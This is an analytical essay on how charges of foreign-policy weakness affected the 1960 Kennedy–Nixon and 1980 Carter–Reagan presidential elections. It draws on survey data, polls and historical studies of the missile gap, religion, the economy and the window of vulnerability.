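Kennedy was a Catholic, and many Protestants feared that a Catholic president would take instructions from the pope. In the Michigan survey, he won 81 percent of Catholics and 37 percent of Protestants. Four years earlier, Stevenson had won about half of Catholics and 36 percent of Protestants. On these figures, Kennedy's religion seems to have gained him about 30 points among Catholics without reducing his support among Protestants below Stevenson's.

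Converse compares Kennedy's vote with the vote a Democrat would normally have received in 1960. Eisenhower had drawn Democrats of both faiths in about equal proportions, so without him both Catholics and Protestants should have become more Democratic. Catholics would normally have voted 62 to 64 percent Democratic, and the Democratic share among Protestants would have risen most of the way back to 50 percent. Compared with those expected shares, Kennedy gained 17 to 19 points among Catholics and lost perhaps ten among Protestants.

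Church attendance provides the best evidence that religion caused these changes. Among Protestant Democrats outside the South, 36 percent of regular churchgoers voted for Nixon, against 11 percent of those who seldom went and 6 percent of those who never did. In the South, the figures were 40 percent of regular churchgoers and 18 percent of those who seldom went. In 1956, defection among Protestant Democrats had varied only between 25 and 31 percent. Some groups are very small (only 18 of the Protestant Democrats surveyed outside the South never went to church). But the same pattern appears in both regions and among independents, and it is hard to think of another issue that would have produced it.

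Converse and colleagues estimate that Kennedy's religion lost him a net 2.2 percent of the two-party vote, or about 1.5 million votes, more than ten times his winning margin. Catholics made up roughly a quarter of voters, so their extra support gained him more than four points nationally. This implies that he lost more than six points nationally from Protestants voting against him.

Even if Kennedy's religion lost him popular votes overall, it may have gained him electors. Many of the lost votes were in the South, where the Democrats could often lose some and still carry the state, while many of the Catholic gains came in closely fought northern states such as Illinois and New Jersey. By late November, a narrow consensus of experts held that his religion had helped him more than it hurt him in the election's result.

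Researchers can use surveys to identify regular churchgoers who left Kennedy much more easily than voters who left Nixon over the missile gap, because no trait comparable to church attendance marks the second group. Both parties contained many people who feared the Soviets, and both candidates promised to stand up to the Soviet Union.

### The recession and the debates

A recession began in the spring of 1960, only two years after the previous one had ended, and unemployment rose from about 5 percent to just over 6 percent by October. Nixon later put much of the blame for his defeat on the downturn. TIME's *The Thin Edge* (1960), a report written three weeks before the election, described growing fear of recession as an advantage for the Democrats and Nixon's experience in foreign affairs as one for the Republicans. Its correspondents found that peace still mattered more than the economy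 in most of the country.

Voters who turned to Kennedy because of the recession were performance voters, but they are difficult to separate from those who responded to the charge of weakness. Kennedy's promise to "get America moving again" covered both economic growth and defence, and he said the country was falling behind the Soviet Union in both. A laid-off steelworker who liked the slogan might not have known which part had persuaded him.

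Kennedy and Nixon also held the first televised debates between presidential candidates. More than 60 million people watched the first one, on 26 September. Kennedy looked rested, while Nixon, who had recently been in hospital with an infected knee, looked pale and tired. Gallup's polls shifted slightly around that time.

| Gallup poll, 1960 | Kennedy | Nixon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July to 4 August | 44 | 50 |
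| 25 to 30 August | 48 | 47 |
| 9 to 14 September | 46 | 47 |
| 28 September to 2 October | 49 | 46 |
| 18 to 23 October | 49 | 45 |
| 30 October to 4 November | 49 | 48 |

Kennedy went from one point behind to three points ahead in polling around the time of the first debate. That would fit with the debate having helped him, but a poll of ordinary size could show the same change by chance. He had already made up a larger deficit in August, before any of the debates.

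The popular claim that television viewers thought Kennedy had won the first debate and radio listeners thought Nixon had rests on a market survey by Sindlinger & Company. In that survey, 49 percent of radio listeners chose Nixon and 21 percent Kennedy, while television viewers split almost evenly, with 30 percent for Kennedy and 29 percent for Nixon. The company never published details of its sample. By 1960 almost nine in ten households had a television. Those without one were mostly in rural areas, particularly in the South and West, where there were few Catholics, so many of the radio listeners had probably preferred Nixon from the start.

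There is better support for the simpler view that the debates helped to bring Democrats back to Kennedy, which fits the Michigan evidence. TIME reported that the debates had raised his stature "as a man of decision", and that Democrats who had been cool towards him since his nomination were now backing him enthusiastically. According to the JFK Library's history of the campaign, questions about his experience and maturity faded almost overnight after the first debate. That debate was about domestic policy. Kennedy opened it by linking strength at home to the contest with Moscow, but the missile gap was not its main subject, so much of the improvement in his image probably came from how he looked and spoke.

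### Whom voters trusted with the Soviets

According to figures cited by Friedman, 61 percent of voters in 1960 named foreign policy as the country's most important problem, a share that no later presidential election year has exceeded. More than half of Americans thought war with the Soviet Union was inevitable, and nearly half believed the Soviets led in missiles. In May, a summit with Khrushchev had collapsed after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Fidel Castro's Cuba, 90 miles from Florida, was becoming a Soviet ally.

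Conditions were nearly ideal for Kennedy to accuse the administration of weakness. But when voters care more about an issue, it helps the candidate they trust more on it, and for most of the year that was Nixon. Voters saw him as more mature and experienced, and he led in the polls after the party conventions. The 61 percent therefore included many people whose concern about the Soviets was a reason to vote for Nixon.

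Eisenhower, whose restraint Kennedy was attacking, was also popular. TIME reported that his approval was 58 percent in a late October Gallup poll and had averaged 61 percent over his last year in office. Harry Truman, the previous president, had stood at 32 percent in October 1952, just before his party lost to Eisenhower. People may have approved of Eisenhower for keeping the peace, or simply because they liked him, without approving of his missile programme. But if his restraint towards Moscow had angered the public, his approval would probably have been lower.

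Eisenhower's approval was also well above Nixon's share of the vote, so many people who liked the president must have voted for Kennedy. These voters had not turned against the administration as a whole, but may have doubted that Nixon was another Eisenhower. Eisenhower had given them reason for doubt in August, when a reporter asked him for a major idea of Nixon's that he had adopted. "If you give me a week, I might think of one," he answered. He later said he had been joking, but the Democrats put the remark in a television advertisement. The remark, which had nothing to do with the missile gap, hurt Nixon's claim to experience.

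Eisenhower campaigned hard for Nixon in the last ten days. By election day Kennedy's lead in the Gallup poll had shrunk from four points to one, and several important states seemed to be moving towards Nixon. The change in the poll is small enough to be chance, but observers at the time thought Eisenhower had helped. Eisenhower's limited involvement in the campaign, rather than his policies, may have hurt Nixon.

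### Quemoy and Matsu

Nixon accused Kennedy of weakness too, in a dispute over Quemoy and Matsu. The Nationalist government on Taiwan still held these two small groups of islands just off mainland China. Kennedy said they lay outside the American treaty to defend Taiwan. Nixon said the treaty covered them and that giving them up would invite further Communist aggression. The argument took up much of the third debate, on 13 October.

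Nixon took the hawkish side on defending Quemoy and Matsu, and more people agreed with him than disagreed. TIME reported that the pollster Samuel Lubell found 47 percent shared Nixon's view that "we can't give in to the Communists anywhere", while 29 percent said the islands were not worth fighting for. TIME thought the issue was dangerous for Kennedy, and observers later partly credited it for Nixon's late recovery in the campaign.

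The dispute makes 1960 a poor test of whether voters punish restraint. Kennedy was the more hawkish candidate on defence spending and Nixon on the islands. Voters who wanted the toughest policy towards the Communists had a reason to choose either man, and each presumably lost some votes for seeming soft. Kennedy's victory could mean that voters cared more about missiles than about Quemoy, or equally that neither issue mattered much compared with party and religion.

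In *Leadership Experience in the Cold War* (2017), a chapter on the campaign, Sylvia Ellis argues that Kennedy mishandled all three foreign issues that became prominent in 1960: Cuba, the Soviets, and the islands of Quemoy and Matsu. He still persuaded enough voters that they could trust him to lead the country abroad. Ellis also takes up the historian Robert Divine's earlier question of why Kennedy did not win by more after so many recent American defeats. His religion and Eisenhower's popularity are part of the answer. But if failures abroad had turned large numbers of voters against the administration, the candidate of the majority party should have won more than 50.1 percent.

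### How the charge may have helped Kennedy

The strongest argument that the missile-gap charge affected the election is that it may have reduced Nixon's initial advantage on the subject that worried voters most. That could have won Kennedy votes even from people who had no opinion about the size of the missile force. The charge could have done this by giving Kennedy something confident to say about defence and by turning Nixon's eight years in office from a qualification into a record he had to defend.

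Jacobs and Shapiro (1994), in *Issues, Candidate Image, and Priming*, studied how Kennedy's campaign used its private polls. Priming is the idea that people judge a politician by whatever is on their minds, so a candidate can change how voters judge him by talking constantly about one subject. They found that Kennedy's policy positions were related to the results of these polls. From the campaign's archives and interviews, they concluded that he deliberately used popular issues more to influence how voters judged his personal qualities than to attract people who agreed with him on policy.

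This agrees with Kennedy's advisers' memos about using foreign policy to improve his image. It differs from Friedman's account only in that Friedman thinks Kennedy's main defence promise was unpopular. Both can be right if defence was an exception to a generally popular programme, or if the promise seemed more attractive as part of a campaign for national renewal than in a poll question about the budget.

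It is uncertain how closely the polls guided Kennedy. The Democratic party's programme might have matched public opinion without them. Kennedy's speechwriter Sorensen later complained that Harris's polls contained very little about issues. They showed, for example, that people wanted lower taxes and a balanced budget and opposed communism and war. Altschuler, in *The First Modern Presidential Campaign* (1995), compared Harris's figures with the votes cast in the Wisconsin primary, an early contest for the Democratic nomination. Harris had overestimated Kennedy's support in eight of the ten congressional districts, in one case by more than ten points. Kennedy grew more sceptical of polls as the year went on. But Sorensen competed with Harris for influence over Kennedy, and Altschuler's comparison covers the primaries, not the campaign against Nixon.

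Jacobs and Shapiro's work is also about the campaign's aims. Showing that the strategy worked would require evidence that voters who heard more about defence came to think better of Kennedy as a leader and then changed their vote. The 1960 surveys did not measure leadership strength in a standard way, so nobody can now trace those steps for individual voters. Kennedy gained ground in the polls between August and October while he was attacking the administration's record, which is consistent with such an effect. But during those months he was also debating on television, the economy was getting worse, and reluctant Democrats were returning to their party.

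The charge may also have protected Kennedy. By the time Nixon called him soft over Quemoy and Matsu, he had spent two years demanding more missiles, which made him a harder target than a young senator who had said nothing about defence. If the charge did protect him, it prevented losses that nobody can count.

### How large an effect is possible

The Michigan estimates suggest that a typical Democrat should have won 53 or 54 percent of the two-party vote, and that Kennedy's religion reduced his share by 2.2 points, leaving about 51 to 52 percent. He won 50.1 percent, so everything else in the campaign, taken together, helped Nixon by roughly one or two points.

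"Everything else" includes the missile gap, the recession and the debates, which probably helped Kennedy, and Nixon's experience and Eisenhower's support, which probably helped Nixon. If the recession and the debates together gained Kennedy two points, and the missile gap another five, Nixon's advantages must have gained him eight or nine. A smaller figure for the missile gap is more plausible, because Nixon lacked Eisenhower's appeal, though eight or nine points is possible, since Eisenhower had drawn far more than that from the Democrats in 1956. The calculation subtracts one uncertain estimate from another, so it can't distinguish an effect of one point from none.

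Kennedy did not exceed the Democrats' normal vote, which counts against the idea that he won because of widespread anger about Eisenhower's restraint. Such anger should have lifted the majority party's candidate above that level unless something equally strong was holding him back, and religion alone was not strong enough to do that. Eisenhower's approval ratings and Nixon's long lead on foreign affairs also make the idea unlikely. These separate pieces of evidence have different weaknesses but support the same conclusion.

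Kennedy's lead was so narrow that the charge could have decided the election even if it won over only a tiny fraction of voters, and the memos and polls give some reason to think it did help him. No survey from the time can settle whether it was decisive, because the popular vote would have been tied if one voter in 1,200 had switched from Kennedy to Nixon, and that is less than one person in the ANES sample.

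## The charge of weakness against Carter, 1977 to 1980

Jimmy Carter's critics had begun to build the case that he was weak before he took office. It came to cover almost everything his administration did abroad, whereas Kennedy's charge in 1960 was mainly about missiles.

Carter inherited détente from two Republican presidents. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), reached in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers on each side but did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry. By then engineers could put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. SALT II, which Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in Vienna in June 1979, gave both sides equal totals and capped the launchers for these multiple-warhead missiles. It would run until the end of 1985 if two-thirds of the Senate approved it.

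According to American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996), Carter expected to finish the SALT II treaty quickly and move on to deep cuts in nuclear arms. He opened with a far-reaching proposal because he believed Soviet leaders also saw the need to confront the nuclear danger, as the Arms Control Association's *President Carter's Admirable Arms Control Legacy* recounts. Moscow rejected both that proposal and a more modest one in March 1977.

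### Restraint, setbacks and indecision

Carter's critics ran together his acts of restraint, events he had not chosen, and an impression that he could not make up his mind.

Carter did show restraint on defence, especially early in his presidency. He had promised in 1976 to cut the defence budget. On 30 June 1977 he cancelled the B-1, a supersonic bomber the Air Force wanted to replace its B-52s. Production of the Minuteman III, the newest American intercontinental missile, ended at about the same time. In April 1978 he put off production of the neutron bomb, a warhead designed to kill tank crews with radiation while causing less blast damage than other nuclear weapons. SALT II also restrained American forces, though it bound the Soviets too.

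Carter still modernised the nuclear force. He chose cruise missiles launched from refurbished B-52s over the B-1, an option that *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, judges cheaper and far more effective. He also continued work on a large new land-based missile, the MX, a new submarine missile and a secret stealth bomber. The chapter's main criticism of the B-1 decision is that Carter got nothing for it, when he might have used the bomber as a bargaining chip. Colaresi found that leaders suffer in a similar situation, when they offer a rival cooperation and receive none in return.

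The setbacks came late in Carter's term. On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took 66 hostages, of whom 52 were still captive on election day in 1980. In December 1979 the Soviet army invaded Afghanistan, and critics said American weakness had invited it. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, the most convincing explanation today is that Brezhnev feared a pro-American government on his border and thought détente was already dead, because NATO had just decided to put new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. If so, Western firmness may have contributed as much as restraint did. Nobody can know whether the Soviets would have stayed out if the United States had been stronger.

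Indecision is a different charge from dovishness, since a hawk can also be indecisive. The neutron bomb hurt Carter on both counts, because he asked European allies to accept the weapon and then changed his mind. Even in 1976, a publication that reached President Ford's chief of staff joked that there were two Carters, one who would cut $7 billion from defence and one who would add $30 billion. By June 1980, Reagan's campaign was planning to portray him as "incompetent, indecisive and a weak leader" (Reagan for President, 1980). Its draft plan listed policy reversals to exploit on Korea, defence spending and arms control, but also on the balanced budget and credit policy. Someone persuaded by this list that Carter was weak might have had no view on how he treated Moscow.

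### Who built the charge

Carter's first organised critics were Democrats. After George McGovern's heavy defeat in 1972, a group of them formed the Coalition for a Democratic Majority to pull the party away from his politics. Several became known as neoconservatives, a group of mostly former liberals who thought the party had gone soft on communism after Vietnam. Eugene Rostow, a former State Department official, told WGBH that they made no progress inside the party and decided to try a bipartisan group instead. That group, the Committee on the Present Danger, campaigned for higher defence spending and against SALT II.

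The Online Archive of California dates the committee's official founding meeting to 19 October 1976, two weeks before Carter won the presidency. Its founders already objected to détente as both parties practised it, and Carter's decisions in office later gave them examples.

The committee's most effective member was Paul Nitze, a Democrat who had drafted a famous call for rearmament in 1950 and helped negotiate the first SALT agreement. In July 1976 he and other advisers met Carter in Plains, Georgia. Nitze told the group that within ten years the Soviet Union would be able to survive a nuclear exchange and the United States would not. Others answered that he was assuming the worst about Soviet civil defence and American targeting. Carter did not give him a job. Harold Brown, who became defence secretary, recalled that he had suggested Nitze for a senior Pentagon post and that Carter had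 refused because the meeting had gone so badly.

*The Nitze Scenario* attributes Nitze's later attacks partly to spite. But he had published the same argument in January 1976, when he still hoped to serve a Democratic president, so resentment can explain the tone of the attacks better than their content. Despite their quarrel, he and Carter both wanted new weapons. Carter's team expected the treaty to make Congress more willing to pay for them, while Nitze expected it to lull Congress into spending less.

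In August 1977 Carter invited the committee's leaders to the White House. He wrote in his diary that they "insinuated that we were on the verge of catastrophe". Nitze later lobbied individual senators while they considered the treaty, and wrote to two of them that a Soviet first strike could destroy about 90 percent of American land-based missiles and half of the bombers. Senators could not see the secret war plans they might have used to check his figures. Nitze had kept his security clearances and appeared to know the secrets, which gave him extra authority in 1979. Secrecy had helped the charge of weakness in a different way in 1960, by making it hard for Eisenhower's officials to rebut.

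The New Right, a network of conservative groups that raised money and recruited supporters by post, brought the charge to many more people. Mason reports that its campaign against the Panama Canal treaties added 400,000 names to the mailing lists of Richard Viguerie, a New Right leader. Evangelical groups also opposed SALT. One activist described opposing it as "part of our attitude toward godless communism".

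Ronald Reagan connected these groups. He belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger and was quoting Nitze's 1950 paper on the radio by May 1977. In late 1979 he telephoned Edward Rowny, a general who had testified against SALT II, and Rowny became co-chairman of an advisory group for him. Reagan appealed to Democrats by saying McGovern's wing had captured the administration and abandoned the party's tradition on defence. Because so many Democrats were making the same case, the charge was harder to dismiss as ordinary campaign talk.

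### The window of vulnerability

The experts' case rested on the claim that American land-based missiles were becoming vulnerable to a Soviet attack. The United States kept about 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos. The Soviet Union had about 1,400 intercontinental missiles, and in 1974 it began to deploy large ones with several warheads each. An attacker whose missiles carry one warhead each uses up more missiles than it destroys, because some fail or miss. With ten warheads each, 210 missiles could send two warheads to every American silo and leave almost 1,200 missiles in reserve. In the late 1970s, American analysts often assumed that such an attack could soon destroy about 90 percent of the missiles in silos, according to Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*.

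The result depends heavily on accuracy. Analysts measure it by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. If a warhead has to land within a distance *R* to destroy a silo, its chance of doing so is

*p* = 1 − (1/2)^((*R*/CEP)²)

If a share *r* of warheads work properly, two of them destroy the silo with probability 1 − (1 − *rp*)².

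For American silos, *R* was about 300 metres, based on a figure in *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* (von Hippel, 2024). If four in five warheads work, the attack destroys about 76 percent of the silos with a CEP of 250 metres and about 49 percent with a CEP of 375 metres. A 125-metre difference in accuracy therefore determined whether about a quarter or half of the silos survived, and American analysts had to infer that accuracy from watching Soviet tests.

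Bunn and Tsipis trace the phrase "window of vulnerability" to Soviet tests of an improved guidance system that began in the autumn of 1977. Like the missile gap, the window was mostly a forecast. It was expected to open in the early 1980s, when the Soviets had enough of the improved missiles, and close some years later, when the United States had deployed the MX.

American intelligence estimated in 1980 that even if the United States lost its silos, its bombers and submarines could still destroy more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. Nitze accepted that many of them would survive, but he thought a president would be afraid to use them and would give in. The bombers and submarines were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos, so the president could only attack cities, and the Soviets would then destroy American cities with the missiles they had kept back. Nitze expected Soviet leaders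 to foresee this and take more risks in places such as the Middle East, without needing to start a nuclear war.

Critics disputed several of these steps. Nitze had argued that a war killing 100 million Soviets and 70 million Americans was very different from one with the figures reversed. Brown told Carter that he disagreed, partly because such estimates were far too uncertain to guide anyone's decisions. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1980 that fear of devastation makes deterrence fairly easy, regardless of who has more missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, thought Nitze's scenarios "highly implausible". Yet Bundy also thought the Minuteman missiles were becoming more vulnerable, and few people in power disputed it. The New York Review of Books observed that there was "no dissent on the issue of vulnerability" between the two main candidates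 in 1980.

After the Cold War, researchers gained access to the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior defence industry adviser to the Communist Party's Central Committee. Podvig compared the papers with the American estimates.

| | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the improved missiles (CEP) | 220 to 280 metres | 350 to 400 metres |
| Blast pressure Soviet silos could withstand (pounds per square inch) | 5,000 or more | 1,500 at most |
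| Soviet land-based missile warheads in the late 1980s | about 10,000 | 6,200 to 6,500 planned |

The Soviets did not deploy missiles with an accuracy of 220 metres until 1988. Podvig calculates that their force barely reached the capability American intelligence had credited it with ten years earlier only in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed. The test flights covered shorter distances than a real attack would have, so the missiles' accuracy at full range is uncertain, though it was probably no better.

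Part of the mistake goes back to 1976, when the CIA let "Team B", a panel of outside experts that included Nitze, reassess its evidence on the Soviet Union. The panel took a much darker view of Soviet aims and challenged the agency's accuracy estimate of 470 metres for the first multiple-warhead missiles. Later official estimates assumed about 400 metres. In Soviet records, the figure is 650 to 700 metres.

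*The Nitze Scenario* still maintains that the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, gave Moscow a first-strike capability that it could exploit in a crisis. It offers no test data for this, and the Soviet records are much better evidence of the missile's accuracy. But the fear of a window of vulnerability had more basis than the fear of a missile gap. The Soviets had four launchers in 1960, but by 1979 they had almost 500 multiple-warhead missiles carrying more than 3,000 warheads, and American intelligence had counted those missiles correctly.

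The "window of vulnerability" lost its political force even though no one had closed it. In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft told Reagan that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended putting 100 MX missiles in the existing Minuteman silos that had supposedly been in danger. The Heritage Foundation's *One Cheer for the Scowcroft Commission* objected that the missiles would still be vulnerable there. The Pentagon eventually put 50 in the silos.

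### Carter turns tougher

Carter accepted much of his critics' diagnosis while he was still fighting them over the treaty. From 1977 his staff worked on options for a limited nuclear war, partly so that no president would have to choose between attacking cities and giving in. Nitze did not know about this work. The administration also planned to protect 200 MX missiles by moving them among about 5,000 shelters, along 8,000 miles of special roads in Nevada and Utah. In December 1979, about two weeks before the Soviets invaded Afghanistan, Carter announced a five-year plan to raise defence spending by more than 4 percent a year after inflation.

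Carter went further after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In January 1980 he asked the Senate to put the SALT II treaty aside, blocked the sale of 17 million tonnes of grain to the Soviet Union and requested a larger defence budget. He also pressed for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics, and the American team did not compete. In July he signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for a nuclear build-up and for plans to fight a limited war against military targets.

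Some of these measures changed less than they seemed to. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' oral history *Edward L. Rowny* describes the treaty as "dead in the water for several months" before Carter withdrew it. The United States continued to observe its limits afterward. Some Americans suspected that PD-59 responded to the Republican platform, which said that Carter's nuclear policy left a choice between mutual suicide and surrender. The campaign may have affected the directive's timing, but Carter's staff had been working on the ideas for three years.

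Mason notes that people widely believed Carter opposed higher defence spending when he in fact supported it. The belief had been roughly accurate in 1977, and his opponents had good reason to encourage it. Moving towards their position did not protect him either, because Reagan's strategists planned to use the shift as evidence of poor judgment and weak leadership.

The 1980 election is a poor test of whether voters punish restraint, because by election day Carter was building up the armed forces and on some questions was tougher than Reagan. Reagan opposed the grain embargo and draft registration, which Carter had revived. If Carter lost votes over defence, voters may have been punishing him for his earlier restraint, for restraint they wrongly thought was still his policy, or for changing course. The result doesn't show whether a president who stayed restrained and defended that policy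 would have done better or worse than Carter.

### Keeping Reagan from looking dangerous

Reagan's advisers also saw a risk for their own candidate. In a June 1980 survey, Reagan for President compared the images of the candidates, including John Anderson, a Republican congressman running as an independent. Reagan ranked first and Carter last for having "the strong leadership qualities this country needs", but the order was reversed when the ranking was for who could be trusted not to start a nuclear war.

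The same survey suggested that voters wanted firmness within limits. About 71 percent supported taking some risks to restore American leadership in the world, and on average they placed Reagan almost exactly where they placed themselves. But his strategists warned that inflammatory proposals would drive these voters away. They expected Carter's campaign to call Reagan "dumb, dangerous and deceptive" and to say he would be too close to the nuclear button. Reagan for President therefore concluded that he had to avoid any more "warlike declarations".

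Richard Wirthlin, Reagan's pollster, wrote in March 1980 that the campaign must make Reagan appear "less dangerous in the foreign affairs area". A later memo described voters as torn between wanting a decisive leader abroad and fearing that Reagan would be too quick to use nuclear weapons, and Wirthlin advised talking about peace.

The campaign did this partly by presenting Carter as the real danger. In its plan, the campaign argued that he had failed to send Moscow clear signals and had let conventional forces decline until nuclear war was the only option left. Reagan made the same point more gently with his slogan "peace through strength", which meant that a stronger country would be less likely to have to fight. In a speech called "A Strategy for Peace in the '80s", he said that "peace is made by the fact of strength", by which he meant economic as well as military strength, according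 to Humanities Texas' *Election of 1980 Answer Key*.

Reagan also promised to negotiate. He attacked SALT II but not arms control in general, and in a speech reproduced in Alpha History's *Reagan explains his foreign policy*, he said he would "sit down with the Soviet Union for as long as it takes" to reach a balanced agreement. He was trying to keep hawkish voters, at 6 on the seven-point scale used to study issue voting, without frightening those at the midpoint of 4.

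Carter told audiences that the election would help to decide "whether we have war or peace", and by mid-October he had drawn level with Reagan in the polls. Mason credits the attacks with raising doubts about Reagan and distracting voters from the economy, though they also made Carter look mean. Reagan's hawkishness lost him some support, and his team worked hard to limit the loss.

Reagan's strategists wanted most of their advertising to deal with the economy, and did not think foreign policy was their best subject. They ranked higher inflation as the future event most likely to damage Carter, followed by failure to free the hostages, a sharp rise in petrol prices and higher unemployment. The missile balance was not on the list, but this is only modest evidence that they thought it unimportant, because the list covered events and the missile balance was a long-standing worry.

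The two candidates debated on 28 October. Carter said that his thirteen-year-old daughter, Amy, had named nuclear weapons as the most important issue, and a panel of voters assembled by the *New York Times* burst out laughing. Reagan spoke repeatedly of peace. He closed by asking whether people were better off and whether the country was as strong and respected as before, so voters could judge Carter on results without needing an opinion about the B-1 or SALT II.

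## What decided the 1980 election

Reagan won 50.8 percent of the vote on 4 November 1980, against 41.0 percent for Carter and 6.6 percent for Anderson. Carter had lost nine points since 1976, but Reagan did only two or three points better than Gerald Ford, the Republican Carter beat that year. If people had deserted Carter mainly because they thought he was soft on Moscow, Reagan, the more hawkish candidate, should have gained more. But Anderson's candidacy makes this hard to judge, because he may have taken moderate Republicans from Reagan while hawkish Democrats replaced them.

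Voters may have punished Carter for restraint towards the Soviets, for visible failures such as the hostage crisis, or for the economy. The 1980 ANES surveys, which ran through the year, help separate these explanations because researchers can check which opinions changed as Carter lost support. Miller and Shanks (1981), in *Policy Directions and Presidential Leadership*, used the surveys to divide Reagan's lead among its possible causes.

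### The economy

Average family income in 1980 was 5 percent lower, after inflation, than when Carter took office. Prices were rising by more than 12 percent a year, eight million people were unemployed, and on election day banks were charging their best customers 15.5 percent interest. Mason, who gives these figures, thinks hard times probably influenced the result more than events abroad did, and most analysts agree.

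Economists such as Ray Fair forecast elections by relating the governing party's past results to economic growth and inflation. Any model of that kind would predict a poor result for a president with figures like Carter's. *Party Competition and Media Messages* credits another forecaster, the political scientist Steven Rosenstone, with considerable success through 1980. But an accurate forecast doesn't rule out the other explanations. Carter's troubles at home and abroad happened at the same time, and the energy crisis was part of both, so a model could easily attribute to the economy votes that he lost over Iran or Afghanistan.

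In the ANES survey, 71 percent of respondents said that business conditions were worse than a year earlier. That share had not passed 37 percent in any of the four previous surveys. Interviewers also asked respondents to name the most important problems facing the government, and allowed more than one answer.

| Problem named, 1980 (percent) | January | April | June | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
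| Inflation | 36 | 48 | 40 | 54 |
| National defence | 12 | 8 | 16 | 25 |
| Hostages in Iran | 29 | 34 | 25 | 25 |
| Other foreign policy | 48 | 32 | 27 | 31 |

The share of people who mentioned unemployment rose from 9 percent in April to 30 percent in November. The share in the "other foreign policy" category fell, largely because people soon stopped mentioning the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, which Carter had called the most serious foreign crisis since the Second World War.

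The timing of Carter's fall in approval weakens the economic explanation. In January, 83 percent already thought the national economy had got worse over the past year, yet more people approved of his performance than disapproved. By November his approval had collapsed, although the share who thought the economy had got worse was almost the same, at 81 percent. Discontent with the economy must have combined with something else, or people must have taken several months to blame him for it.

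Surveys of individuals can also understate how much the economy hurt Carter. When four in five people agree that the economy is getting worse, that opinion doesn't help distinguish Carter's voters from Reagan's, even if it has lowered Carter's support everywhere.

*Identificazione partitica, personalità dei candidati e programma politico nelle elezioni presidenziali americane* (Corbetta, 1981) compares Carter's vote in each social group with its normal vote, the result expected from party loyalties alone. Carter fell 4.3 points short among people with the lowest incomes and 22.5 points short among those with the highest. If hardship had simply driven people to Reagan, the larger shortfall would have been among the poor. However, richer voters may have cared more about taxes and inflation, and poorer voters had reason to fear what Reagan would do to social programmes.

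### The hostages and Carter's image as a leader

The seizure of the US embassy in Tehran initially made Carter more popular. Mason cites a comparison of 41 foreign crises from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which the hostage crisis produced one of the four largest increases in support for a president. The increase was still visible in February 1980 but had disappeared by April.

| 1980 | Approval of Carter | Approval on inflation | Strong leadership, compared with Reagan |
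|---|---|---|---|
| February | +18 | −30 | −15 |
| April | −12 | −48 | −52 |
| June | −23 | −49 | −64 |
| October | −18 | −49 | −42 |

The first two columns show the percentage who approved of Carter minus the percentage who disapproved. The third shows the percentage who thought Carter would provide strong leadership minus the percentage who thought Reagan would. Miller and Shanks found that these comparisons changed almost entirely because people thought less of Carter rather than more of Reagan.

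Carter had already toughened his policy towards Moscow, and in April 1980 he sent a military force to rescue the hostages. The mission failed when helicopters broke down in the Iranian desert. People increasingly saw him as a weak leader while his policies were getting tougher, which suggests that they were judging him more by results than by how much restraint he showed.

The hostage crisis also suggests that Carter's caution was not what turned most voters against him. According to Mason, most Americans still broadly supported his cautious handling of the crisis in 1980, even as they grew dissatisfied with him. He was patient both in the winter, when his approval was high, and in the summer, when it was low and the hostages were still captive. Some voters surely blamed his caution for this continued captivity, but if most had, his approach would not have kept its support.

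The crisis accounted for only part of Carter's decline. Approval of his handling of inflation also fell sharply between February and April, and Edward Kennedy, his rival for the Democratic nomination, was attacking him from the left. By the eve of the election only 39 percent approved of Carter, according to a paper by Arthur Miller and Martin Wattenberg that Corbetta cites. Ford, who lost narrowly in 1976, had 56 percent approval at the same point in that campaign.

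There is no good estimate of how many votes Carter lost because of the hostage crisis. Miller and Shanks describe the public's ratings of his handling of the crisis as disastrous, but they left those ratings out of their model of the vote because they wanted more general measures of performance. Some of the damage may therefore appear in their results under other headings, including dissatisfaction with defence.

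### The demand for defence spending

In June 1980, 60 percent of Americans told the ANES that the country was spending too little on defence, and 11 percent said it was spending too much. In the 1960 Gallup poll, only 22 percent had said "too little". The questions were not identical, but the gap is too wide for wording to explain. Reagan's promised build-up had majority support, unlike the one Kennedy campaigned for in 1960.

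Public opinion had been moving this way for several years. Mason reports that the share of Americans with a highly unfavourable view of the Soviet Union rose from about one in five in 1973 to one in three by 1980. Bartels (1991), in *Constituency Opinion and Congressional Policy Making*, found that supporters of higher defence spending slightly outnumbered supporters of cuts even before the events in Iran and Afghanistan. Their lead grew to about 40 percentage points in the first half of 1980 and stayed there through the campaign. In 107 of the 108 congressional districts that the ANES sampled, the average respondent wanted to spend more on defence.

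On average, people also placed themselves closer to Reagan than to Carter on defence spending and relations with the Soviet Union. Corbetta used the ANES scales to calculate how far the average respondent was from where they placed each candidate. On defence spending, respondents were 1.4 points more hawkish than Carter and 0.3 points less hawkish than Reagan. On relations with the Soviet Union, the distances were 1.1 and 0.4 points. On government services, the two candidates were about equally far away.

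The campaign seems to have made defence more salient. Miller and Shanks note that it was the only problem whose growing importance seemed to respond to what the candidates were saying. Mentions of defence tripled between April and November, while opinion on whether to spend more on it hardly changed. We would expect this pattern if the charge of weakness worked mainly by reminding voters of an opinion they already held.

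Yet voters rejected low military spending much more clearly than they rejected détente. The ANES asked people whether the United States should try very hard to get along with Russia or whether trying too hard would be a big mistake. In January, 32 percent favored getting along and 40 percent took the other side. By November the split was almost even, at 33 and 31 percent, and the rest were in the middle or had no view.

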